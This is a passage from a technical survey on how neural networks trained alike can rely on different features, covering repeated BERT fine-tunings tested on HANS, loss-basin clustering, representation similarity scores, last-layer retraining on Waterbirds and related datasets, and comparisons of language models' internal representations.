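The plain and swapped networks have hand-chosen coefficients, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such pairs. Training the same model on the same task many times is one way to test whether it does. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, 100 times on the same data. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but on sentences where two cues conflict, the best model got 55 percent right and the worst got 5 percent.

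### Word overlap against syntax

The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The first case is called entailment. McCoy and colleagues trained the models on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Each model was BERT with a linear classifier on top, and every run started from the same pretrained BERT. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Training adjusted BERT as well as the classifier, so a run could change the representation, the read-out or both.

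On 9,815 new pairs of the same kind, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs on average. All 100 were right about 6,526 pairs and all were wrong about 526. Some models were right and others wrong about the remaining 28 percent.

The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a word-overlap rule labels the pair as entailment. A syntactic rule gives the correct answer because it identifies who visited whom. Word overlap and syntax correspond to *a* and *b* in the earlier example, because they rarely conflict in the training data.

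HANS has only two labels, so guessing would give 50 percent. On false hypotheses made from the premise's words, the models averaged 28 percent. The spread was wide for four of the five constructions tested:

| Premise | False hypothesis | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
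| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every model failed on the passive sentences in the last row, which suggests a structural failure. The seed made a difference only in the first four rows.

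Low accuracy on false hypotheses could also mean that a model is biased toward answering "entailment". HANS can be used to check this because it also contains true hypotheses made from the premise's words. A model that ignored syntax would reject true and false hypotheses about equally often. No model rejected more than 7 percent of the true ones. The weakest model rejected 5 percent of the false ones, so syntax hardly affected its decisions, while the strongest rejected 55 percent. Comparing these rates gives a close but imperfect measure of reliance on syntax. Four of the five constructions appear among both the true and the false hypotheses, but the fifth differs, so part of the comparison changes more than one feature at a time.

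McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They expected more variation if BERT's pretraining were also repeated. To reduce the variation, they proposed giving models stronger built-in preferences or training them on more kinds of sentences.

### Two regions of the loss landscape

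Three later studies examined the same models to see whether the difference on HANS had a counterpart in their parameters or representations. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the parameters. A network's loss depends on its parameters, and researchers often picture this relationship as a landscape in which good models lie in valleys, or *basins*. To test whether models A and B lie in the same basin, Juneja and colleagues mixed their parameters θ in varying proportions,

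θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B for α between 0 and 1

and measured the loss *L* of each mixture on ordinary MNLI data. The height of the barrier between the two models is

max over α of [ *L*(θ(α)) − α*L*(θ_A) − (1 − α)*L*(θ_B) ]

A high barrier means some mixture does much worse than the two models it came from. Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. They then clustered the 100 models into two groups by these distances, without using HANS.

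| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on false word-overlap hypotheses | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Models in the smaller group tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests the assumption that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. A model needs some grasp of sentence structure to make this mistake. Juneja and colleagues concluded that models in the larger group use syntax, including a faulty syntactic shortcut, while those in the smaller group treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

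This difference showed up slightly in the ordinary test scores. The gap of half a percentage point on MNLI is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would probably have avoided the smaller group. But that choice would not have determined how the model treats syntax, because accuracy on the false word-overlap hypotheses still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points within the larger group.

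A barrier is a sign that two networks have found different solutions, but two networks can also rely on different features without a barrier between them. In the earlier example, the *a* model has the coefficients *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and the *b* model has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. The coefficients of any mixture still add up to 1, so every model on the line between them fits the training data perfectly.

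The split was much less pronounced on other tasks. Among 100 BERT models trained to recognise duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues again found two groups, but their average scores on a test with rearranged words differed only slightly (0.436 and 0.424). With more training, models near the boundary sometimes moved into the better group, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Another 48 models were trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and differed only in the order of their training data. One of them stood apart from the rest and did better on unfamiliar material.

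The groups also depended on how fine-tuning began. When Juneja and colleagues first trained the classifier alone and then the whole network, the strong clustering on MNLI disappeared. Starting from a random classifier, as fine-tuning usually does, may therefore be part of why runs end up in different basins.

### Whether similarity scores could have found the difference

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether scores that compare representations track differences in behaviour. Their reference was the model with the best accuracy on the false word-overlap hypotheses. For every other model, they measured how far its representation of ordinary MNLI sentences was from the reference's, and how far its HANS accuracy fell short. A useful measure of distance would rank the models in a similar order to their shortfalls in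 accuracy.

They compared CKA with two alternatives. *Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. *Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis* (PWCCA) finds the directions in two representations along which their activity correlates most strongly, then takes a weighted average of those correlations. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers, for these models and for two other collections.

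| Models | Difference in behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tunings of one BERT | Word overlap in HANS | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Ten smaller BERTs, each fine-tuned ten times | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The same models | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers trained from scratch | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | Not computed |

For the original 100 models, all three measures captured part of the difference without using any HANS sentences. The best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the rankings. In the other collections, where the networks had also been pretrained or trained from separate starting points, the measures were nearly useless.

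Ding and colleagues offered two possible reasons. Accuracy varied less on these other tests, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and separate pretraining may add differences unrelated to the behaviour in question. Their other results make the second reason plausible. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERTs pretrained from different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of a single network. CKA was less sensitive to the seed, but it also failed to detect important changes. The researchers had to delete 97 percent of the components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, before the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between seeds. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion had fallen from 80 to 63 percent.

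In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers where the models diverge. They took the ten models with the best scores on the false word-overlap hypotheses and the ten with the worst, and stitched them together in pairs. Because all 20 models started from the same BERT, the researchers could join the layers directly, without a trained connector, which might learn a solution of its own.

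Joining any two models in the early layers barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. In the last quarter of the network, joins within a group still had little effect, but joins between a good and a bad model reduced accuracy significantly. CKA also separated the groups in the late layers. (One sentence in the paper states the CKA result backwards, but the paper's summary of the distances agrees with the stitching results.) Brown and colleagues concluded that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers and differ in how their final layers use them.

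That conclusion fits the idea of shared features with different weightings, but the evidence is incomplete. The early layers may match only because fine-tuning changed them little. None of the three studies used a probe to test whether the models that fail on HANS still encode who did what to whom. If they do, they have the syntactic feature and give it little weight, but if their late layers have lost it, the representations differ as well. Brown and colleagues also chose their two groups by HANS score and did not try to recover them from the representations alone. Juneja and colleagues recovered two groups without HANS, but they needed HANS to establish what distinguished the groups.

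### The same pattern in genetics

The BERT experiment is a language example of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues found in several other fields. One of their cases, the *polygenic risk score*, resembles the *a* and *b* example. The score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so analysts usually sort them into clusters and include one variant from each. Within the population that supplied the data, it hardly matters which one they choose.

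D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye on a predominantly British population, each using a different selection of variants. All 1,000 performed about equally well on new British data, but their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British test was almost no help in choosing a score for non-British people. The researchers deliberately gave these scores different inputs, whereas the BERT models differed only by chance.

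For deep networks, the study proposes three checks before attributing a difference to underspecification: scores on the special test should vary widely, the ordinary score should not predict them, and the variation should reflect systematic differences between the models. The BERT models clearly pass the first, since their scores span 50 percentage points on the special test and 1.2 on MNLI. They pass the second only partly, because models with higher MNLI accuracy also tended to do better on the false word-overlap hypotheses. Juneja's groups are good evidence that they pass the third.

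### Separating initialization, data order and dropout

McCoy and colleagues varied the classifier's starting parameters and the data order together, so their results don't show which mattered more. In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues separated these influences in small networks trained from scratch. For each of five datasets, they trained one pool of 100 networks that differed only in starting parameters and another that differed only in data order. In a third pool, only *dropout* (randomly switching off units during training) varied, and in a fourth, all three varied. They kept only each pool's Rashomon set.

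On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting parameters had the largest effect. It usually produced the widest range of accuracies, so fewer networks fell in the Rashomon set, but those networks disagreed most about individual cases. Varying all three sources of randomness at once gave results very similar to varying the starting parameters alone. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout gave more consistent predictions. On the two image datasets, the three sources had much more similar effects.

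This ranking may not carry over to fine-tuning, where almost all the starting parameters are the same in every run and only those of the new classifier are random.

The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the task. Apicella and colleagues counted a test case as ambiguous if at least two of the retained networks gave it different labels. Up to about half of the images were ambiguous in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but typically less than a fifth were in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Accuracy within each pool varied by well under one percentage point on both. Because one differing network is enough to make a case ambiguous, the share of ambiguous cases is higher than the rate at which two networks disagree. Among the 100 BERT models, at least 28 percent of the MNLI pairs were ambiguous, although any two models disagreed on only 6.9 percent.

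Apicella and colleagues compared the grounds for decisions in pairs of networks that gave the same label to the same input. They used four attribution methods to identify the parts of the input most relevant to each network's decision, then counted how many the two networks shared. On tabular data, networks with different starting parameters generally had the least overlap, and those with different data orders or dropout had more. So the starting parameters affected the predictions and, apparently, the evidence behind predictions the networks agreed on.

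However, attribution maps are weak evidence of what a network relies on. Different methods can give different maps for the same network and input, so part of the disagreement may come from the method. The overlap also depends on how many parts count as most relevant. If each network's top quarter were chosen at random, the two networks would still share a quarter of those parts on average. A map also scores parts of an input, which need not correspond to the features that matter. On the doctor and lawyer pair, two maps could highlight the same words even if one model used their order and the other ignored it. Swapping the two nouns and checking whether each model's decision changes would distinguish the two models.

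### Language models trained or fine-tuned more than once

*PolyPythias* compared the task performance, representations and course of training of language models pretrained from different seeds, and found language modelling largely stable on average, with some exceptions. But the BERT models were also stable on their ordinary test, so stable averages don't rule out large differences between models when cues conflict.

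Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat the differences between runs as noise. This is reasonable when studying how well a training method works in general, but it is a mistake when studying what one particular model relies on.

The result of a single training run can also be misleading for a much larger model. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, to write shorter and less heavily formatted answers in Korean, then tested whether this had changed its answers to 8,139 questions about social groups. The questions gave too little information to identify anyone, so the correct response was always "unknown". The original model chose the stereotyped answer 16.0 percent of the time. Across three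 training runs with different seeds, this share rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points.

The largest estimate is 2.2 times the smallest, and only the largest is statistically distinguishable from zero. Measuring the same model twice changed the result by only 0.01 points, so the spread did not come from the measurement procedure. All three effects are small in absolute terms, and their spread is far below the 50-point range in the BERT experiment. Three runs are too few to reliably estimate how much results would vary across more seeds.

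Han also worked out where the increase came from. Let *A* be the share of questions the model answers instead of choosing "unknown", and *L* the share of those answers that are stereotyped. The overall share of stereotyped answers is *S* = *AL*, and its change is exactly

Δ*S* = *L*₀Δ*A* + *A*₁Δ*L*

where 0 marks the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. In the first run, the increase of 1.24 points consists of 1.15 from answering more often and 0.09 from the change in *L*. The other two runs were similar. The seeds therefore differed mainly in how ready the model was to answer at all. Han does not conclude that its preference for stereotypes stayed the same, because the fine-tuned model answers a different set of questions and *L* is not comparable between the two.

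In another version of the experiment, the training answers were short but kept their expressions of uncertainty. The share of questions the model answered changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 percentage points across the three seeds. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that this training makes the model more cautious or less cautious, depending on the seed.

### Whether scale shrinks the differences

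*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger pretrained models were less prone to use word overlap, the shortcut in the BERT experiment, after fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning may also reduce this tendency. The paper suggests that larger models have the capacity to learn from the rare training examples in which the shortcut fails. Longer pretraining may have a similar effect. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer and slightly different pretraining. Its fine-tuned versions did much better on the false word-overlap hypotheses and formed no clear groups.

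Models can rely less on a shortcut on average without varying less between seeds. If every model scores close to 100 percent on a test, the spread on that test must be small, but the models may still differ on a harder conflict. Biderman and colleagues point to earlier findings that random variation produces distinct groups of models near the threshold at which an ability emerges. If so, larger models might disagree instead about features they are only beginning to learn. Han's results show that seeds still matter at 27 billion parameters, but they come from a different task and training method, so they can't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk since BERT.

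Answering this directly would require training models from many seeds at each of several sizes and testing them all on the same conflicts. *PolyPythias* makes this possible up to 410 million parameters, far below the size of current models.

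## Bird classifiers that encode the bird but decide by the background

Fine-tuning could change both the representation and the read-out of the 100 BERT models, so their disagreements could have come from either. Freezing every layer except the last removes this ambiguity. Researchers have often done this with Waterbirds, a set of images in which a bird's type usually matches its background. Networks trained on Waterbirds misclassify many of the birds on unusual backgrounds, and retraining only the last layer corrects most of these errors. Retraining works less well when the earlier layers have not learned enough about the feature that should determine the classification.

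### The dataset

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto landscapes from another. A network has to classify the bird in each image as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds appear on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 break this pattern, and the rarest combination, waterbirds on land, has 56. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

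Bird and background resemble *a* and *b* in the earlier example, except that they conflict in a few training images. Researchers sort the images into four groups by bird and background and report the lowest of the four accuracies, called *worst-group accuracy*. A network that used only the background would correctly classify about 95 percent of images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

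### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 image classifier, already pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the usual way. They then discarded the last layer's coefficients and fitted new ones to about 500 held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, leaving the other layers unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent.

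They repeated the procedure on three other datasets, using ResNet-50 for faces and BERT for text:

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Entailment, contradiction or neither (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
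| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The original bird classifier did use the bird. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested such a classifier on the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was about 94 percent, even with its original last layer. A network trained without any conflicting images did equally well on grey but scored only 38.4 percent on the ordinary test. The networks' score for a complete image was also close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Both features therefore contributed to the decision, and on many conflicting images the background outweighed the bird.

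When the researchers used the 500 balanced images to retrain every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 percent. The images alone therefore could not have taught the network enough about birds, which suggests that they instead changed how it weighted what it had already learned.

The weighting also varied much more than the information in the representation. Across eight combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent before retraining the last layer and from 88.0 to 93.1 percent afterwards.

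Much of this information came from pretraining. With a new last layer, a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.7 percent accuracy on the worst group. Without pretraining, retraining the last layer reached 53.9 percent. Waterbirds is apparently too small for a network that starts from random parameters to learn enough about birds. On the much larger CelebA, retraining reached 85.0 percent without pretraining.

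### One representation, two weightings

ResNet-50's last layer receives a representation *h* with 2,048 entries. For two classes, its decision depends on a single score,

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₄₈*h*₂₀₄₈ + *c*

and the network answers "waterbird" if *s* is positive. Retraining replaces the coefficients *w* and the constant *c*, while *h* stays the same for every image. CKA between the old and new networks' representations is therefore exactly 1, and any difference in their decisions must come from the read-out.

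A version with two entries shows why the original coefficients favour the background. Let *t* be +1 if the network detects a waterbird and −1 if it detects a landbird, and suppose it is right 90 percent of the time. Let *g* be +1 for water and −1 for land, with no errors. If the two types of bird are equally common and mistakes about the bird don't depend on the background, the best score for the training data is

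*s* = ln(0.90/0.10) *t* + ln(0.95/0.05) *g* = 2.20*t* + 2.94*g*

In balanced data, the background matches the bird only half the time. Its coefficient becomes ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, and the score is simply 2.20*t*. When the network detects the bird correctly, the scores are:

| Image | Original score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.75 | 2.20 |
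| Landbird on water | 0.75 | −2.20 |
| Landbird on land | −5.14 | −2.20 |

The original read-out misclassifies both conflicting groups even though *t* is correct. Switching the background changes the score by 5.89 before retraining and has no effect afterwards. Switching the bird changes the score by 4.39 both before and after retraining.

On images like those in training, the original coefficients are more accurate than the new ones, at 95 percent versus 90, because the background is useful evidence wherever the correlation holds. Average accuracy fell in the real experiment for a similar reason.

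In this example, retraining on fresh images with the same 95 percent correlation would give the same coefficients. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found much the same in real networks. Earlier work had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both sets, using ResNet-50 and BERT on the four datasets in the results table above. Retraining generally helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it could do harm if the held-out set was less balanced. They attribute most of the earlier gains to hidden improvements in balance, such as giving extra weight to examples the original network got wrong.

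*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied small networks trained on artificial data with a simple misleading feature and a more complex correct one. The networks learned the two features with largely separate groups of neurons. Retraining worked by reducing the last layer's weights on the neurons that encoded the misleading feature. When that feature was strongly correlated with the label, those neurons kept encoding it long after the network had learned the correct feature.

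### When the representation falls short

A new read-out can use only what the representation contains. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46 percent of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin near the lesion, and none of the malignant cases did. The researchers digitally added patches to malignant images to fill the missing group in the balanced and test sets.

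| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent in the group that started out worst. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose only to 77.7 percent.

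Retraining had set 96 percent of the last layer's coefficients to zero, yet some of the remaining neurons still responded to patches. They responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. A read-out can scale such a neuron up or down but can't separate the two features within it, so it could cancel the patch only by using other neurons. The evidence comes from a few activation maps, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate, and they don't extend their conclusion to other datasets.

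The group accuracies also suggest that the patch still affects the network's decisions. After retraining, the network recognised malignant lesions more often when they had a patch, although in the original training data only benign lesions had patches. The new read-out may have learned to recognise the digitally added patches, in which case the balanced set introduced a new shortcut.

Retraining the last layer can also fall short when a misleading feature is perfectly reliable in training. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars, trucks, dogs and cats. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs, so a network that used the digit only had to distinguish vehicles from animals. On test images that paired digits and photographs freely, accuracy was 49.2 percent. Retraining the last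 layer raised it to 68.1 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for a network trained on the photographs alone.

The network could still tell vehicles from animals about 97 percent of the time, before and after retraining. It had learned this distinction, which the digit did not reveal, but had only partly learned the ones the digit did reveal, such as car versus truck. This network therefore differs from the one trained on photographs alone partly in its representation, and not just in its weighting.

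A few exceptions to the correlation can make a large difference. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test in which a digit predicted whether a photograph showed a car or a truck. When the digit was right 99 percent of the time, retraining the last layer made the network almost as accurate as one trained on the photographs without digits. Retraining was much less effective when the digit was always right. The result was then about the same as retraining a network that had learned only to recognise digits, which reached 61.4 percent accuracy.

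Qiu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose the misleading feature agrees with the correct one in a fraction λ of the training cases, and the network already uses the misleading feature as well as possible. In their idealised model, the gradient that drives learning of the correct feature is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95, 0.04 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1, where using the misleading feature leaves no training errors to correct. Pretraining can avoid this problem by supplying the correct feature in advance, as it did for birds.

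Noise matters too. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which the correct feature predicts the label with noise of variance η_c², and the misleading feature follows the label with noise of variance η_m². The best solution for the training data gives the correct feature a share of the total weight equal to

η_m² / (η_c² + η_m²)

If η_c is smaller than η_m, then after enough training and a new last layer, the error is at most

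(1 + η_c²/η_m²) × the lowest possible error

For example, if η_c² is a quarter of η_m², the correct feature gets 80 percent of the weight and the error is at most 1.25 times the minimum. If η_c² is four times η_m², the correct feature gets only 20 percent. The hidden layer has fewer entries than the input, so it mixes the two features, and a read-out that amplifies the weak correct signal also amplifies noise from the misleading feature. Ye and colleagues prove that the error can then be far above the minimum. In their experiments on two-part images, ordinary training in such conditions made a pretrained network's features worse for retraining than they were at the start.

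They place Waterbirds among the favourable cases, with no noise in the bird labels and 5 percent in the background. Hill and colleagues note that some bird labels are wrong, so their noise is not quite zero, but it is probably still well below 5 percent.

Retraining the last layer may also change a preference without reversing it. When shape and texture conflict in an image, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 decides by shape only 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, but training the whole network on those images gives 81.4 percent.

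### Larger pretrained models

In 2025, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* described last-layer retraining as the state-of-the-art approach to improving accuracy on the worst-performing group. Newer image models still need it. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and a newer model of the same kind, SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds. With the pretrained network frozen and a last layer trained on the usual unbalanced images, worst-group accuracy was 61.6 percent for CLIP and 67.4 percent for SigLIP 2. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 91.3 and 92.2 percent.

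When Zaazou and Thomas removed all the conflicting images from the training data, the ordinary last layer's worst-group accuracy fell to 24.5 percent for CLIP and 21.9 percent for SigLIP 2. The frozen networks had not changed, so the fall came entirely from the last layer. They did not try balanced retraining here because it requires conflicting images.

They also found that both models represent an image as roughly the sum of its object and its background. The cosine similarity between a combined image's representation and the sum of its parts' representations averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. Their remedy trains the network to give an object nearly the same representation on any background. This raised worst-group accuracy above 91 percent even without conflicting images in the bird-classification data, but it made the models worse at recognising scenes. The remedy fixes the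 decision by removing background information from the representation, whereas a new last layer leaves that information in place.

Recent studies have reduced large language models' reliance on misleading features in other ways. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2026) compares a model's activations on 20 problems with its activations on altered versions, such as ones with irrelevant details added, then edits the model's parameters to suppress the directions associated with faulty reasoning. Across five reasoning models, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on altered problems and 2 points on the originals. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard et al., 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It uses another model to rewrite each input with different values of the misleading feature, then takes a weighted average of the original model's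 predictions. The results came close to those of fine-tuning on balanced data.

Both methods can reduce a language model's dependence on a misleading feature without retraining the model. Neither compares two read-outs of one fixed representation, so they don't show whether the fault lay in the last layer.

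## Language models compared before and after the decision

Researchers could hold the representation fixed in the bird classifiers and change only the read-out, but this is impossible with separately trained language models because all their layers differ. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) instead estimated where in each model the decision begins and compared the models before and after that point. The models' representations were alike before it and much less alike after it. Usama and Chang concluded that language models encode problems in a common way but reason about them differently. Their evidence that the models reason differently is weak. Kaixiang Shu's study of single networks is more informative about weighting, because it measures how far an internal edit moves a decision.

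### Sixteen models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang took 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main comparison covered all 91 pairs of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters as a check on scale. For each problem, they recorded each model's representation at every layer at the last input token, before the model had written anything. They compared these representations using linear CKA, without the calibration that Gröger and colleagues recommend.

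| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Before the decision stage / after it | 0.875 / 0.274 |
| Problems most models failed / problems most models solved | 0.897 / 0.830 |
| Both models wrong / both models right | 0.959 / 0.897 |
| Different answers / same answer | 0.951 / 0.906 |
| Untrained models / trained models | 0.864 / 0.612 |

The rows come from different sets of layers and problems, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

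The second row shows that the models were more alike on "failed" problems, which at most four of the 14 models got right, than on "solved" problems, which at least ten got right. If models converge because they capture reality, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Mutual nearest neighbours gave the same ordering, and the gap was about as large when Usama and Chang added the two largest models.

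But the pattern depends on the subject. The gap was 0.110 in science and 0.084 on misconceptions, but only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, though they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. For the other subjects, they propose that hard problems make a model spread its attention thinly over the input, which limits how much models can differ. Attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but they did not test whether diffuse attention causes the similarity.

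### Locating the decision stage

Usama and Chang located the boundary by training a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would get the problem right. The decision stage starts at the first layer where the probe beats chance. "Before" and "after" therefore refer to depth in the network. At both stages, the model has read the problem but not yet begun its answer.

The boundary used here is the point where success becomes predictable, which may be well before the model has chosen an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used activations recorded just after a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Their probes, trained on trivia, also worked on other sets of factual questions. Such a probe may only detect that a question is hard. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on the same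 kind of activations can predict both how difficult people find a question and how often the model succeeds at it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a more direct method for multiple-choice questions, training probes to detect which option is winning before the model gives its answer.

Information that affects a model's output can be readable many layers before it has any effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's expertise level was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

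Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference in activations between two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added it to one of them at layer *L*. They measured the effect as

*E*(*L*) = (*p*_patched − *p*_target) / (*p*_source − *p*_target)

where each *p* is the confidence of a probe at the last layer that the partner has the source conversation's level of expertise. The target is the conversation they edited. A value of 0 means that the edit had no effect at the last layer, and 1 means that it had its full effect. The value was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Some of this rise is to be expected, since an edit close to the last layer passes through fewer layers that could alter it. But the edits at later layers also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens, while those at layer 8 changed almost none. A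 boundary based on a probe would put the start of the decision far too early in this case.

### What the similarity scores show

CKA fell from 0.875 before the decision to 0.274 after it, and the gap was more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. But Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", and they don't explain how this fits with 0.274 after the decision.

A few very large activations can also distort CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained copies with random parameters. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores were instead higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at about 0.05. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low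 CKA to a few activations that become very large in training. Usama and Chang give nearest-neighbour scores for the difficulty result but only CKA for the two stages, so the late drop in CKA they report could have the same cause.

Even if the drop in similarity were real, it would not show that the models reason differently. Late layers prepare the next token, and these models divide text into different tokens, so two models could reach the same answer by the same reasoning and still have different representations in their late layers. More generally, Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks with dissimilar representations can compute the same function.

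The high CKA before the decision, 0.875 for the early layers, is also not good evidence that the models have learned the same things, because Usama and Chang found that untrained models averaged 0.864. They accept that much of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than learning. Their nearest-neighbour scores were higher for untrained models than for trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), so a few large activations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. This conflicts with Cárdenas Piepereit's result, but that study compared one pair of models on 24 pairs of concepts.

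### The cross-model probe and the ablation

Usama and Chang next tested whether models share information about correctness. They trained a probe on one model's representations to predict when that model would be right, then applied it to a second model to do the same. The average accuracy was 66 percent. A probe trained on shuffled labels reached 55 percent, but always guessing the more common outcome would have reached 62.9 percent, so the gain is only about three percentage points. Usama and Chang don't explain how a probe fitted to one model's layer can run on a layer of a different width in another model.

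To test whether the models use this information, they removed it. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the part of the representation most predictive of correctness, the ablation replaces the representation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

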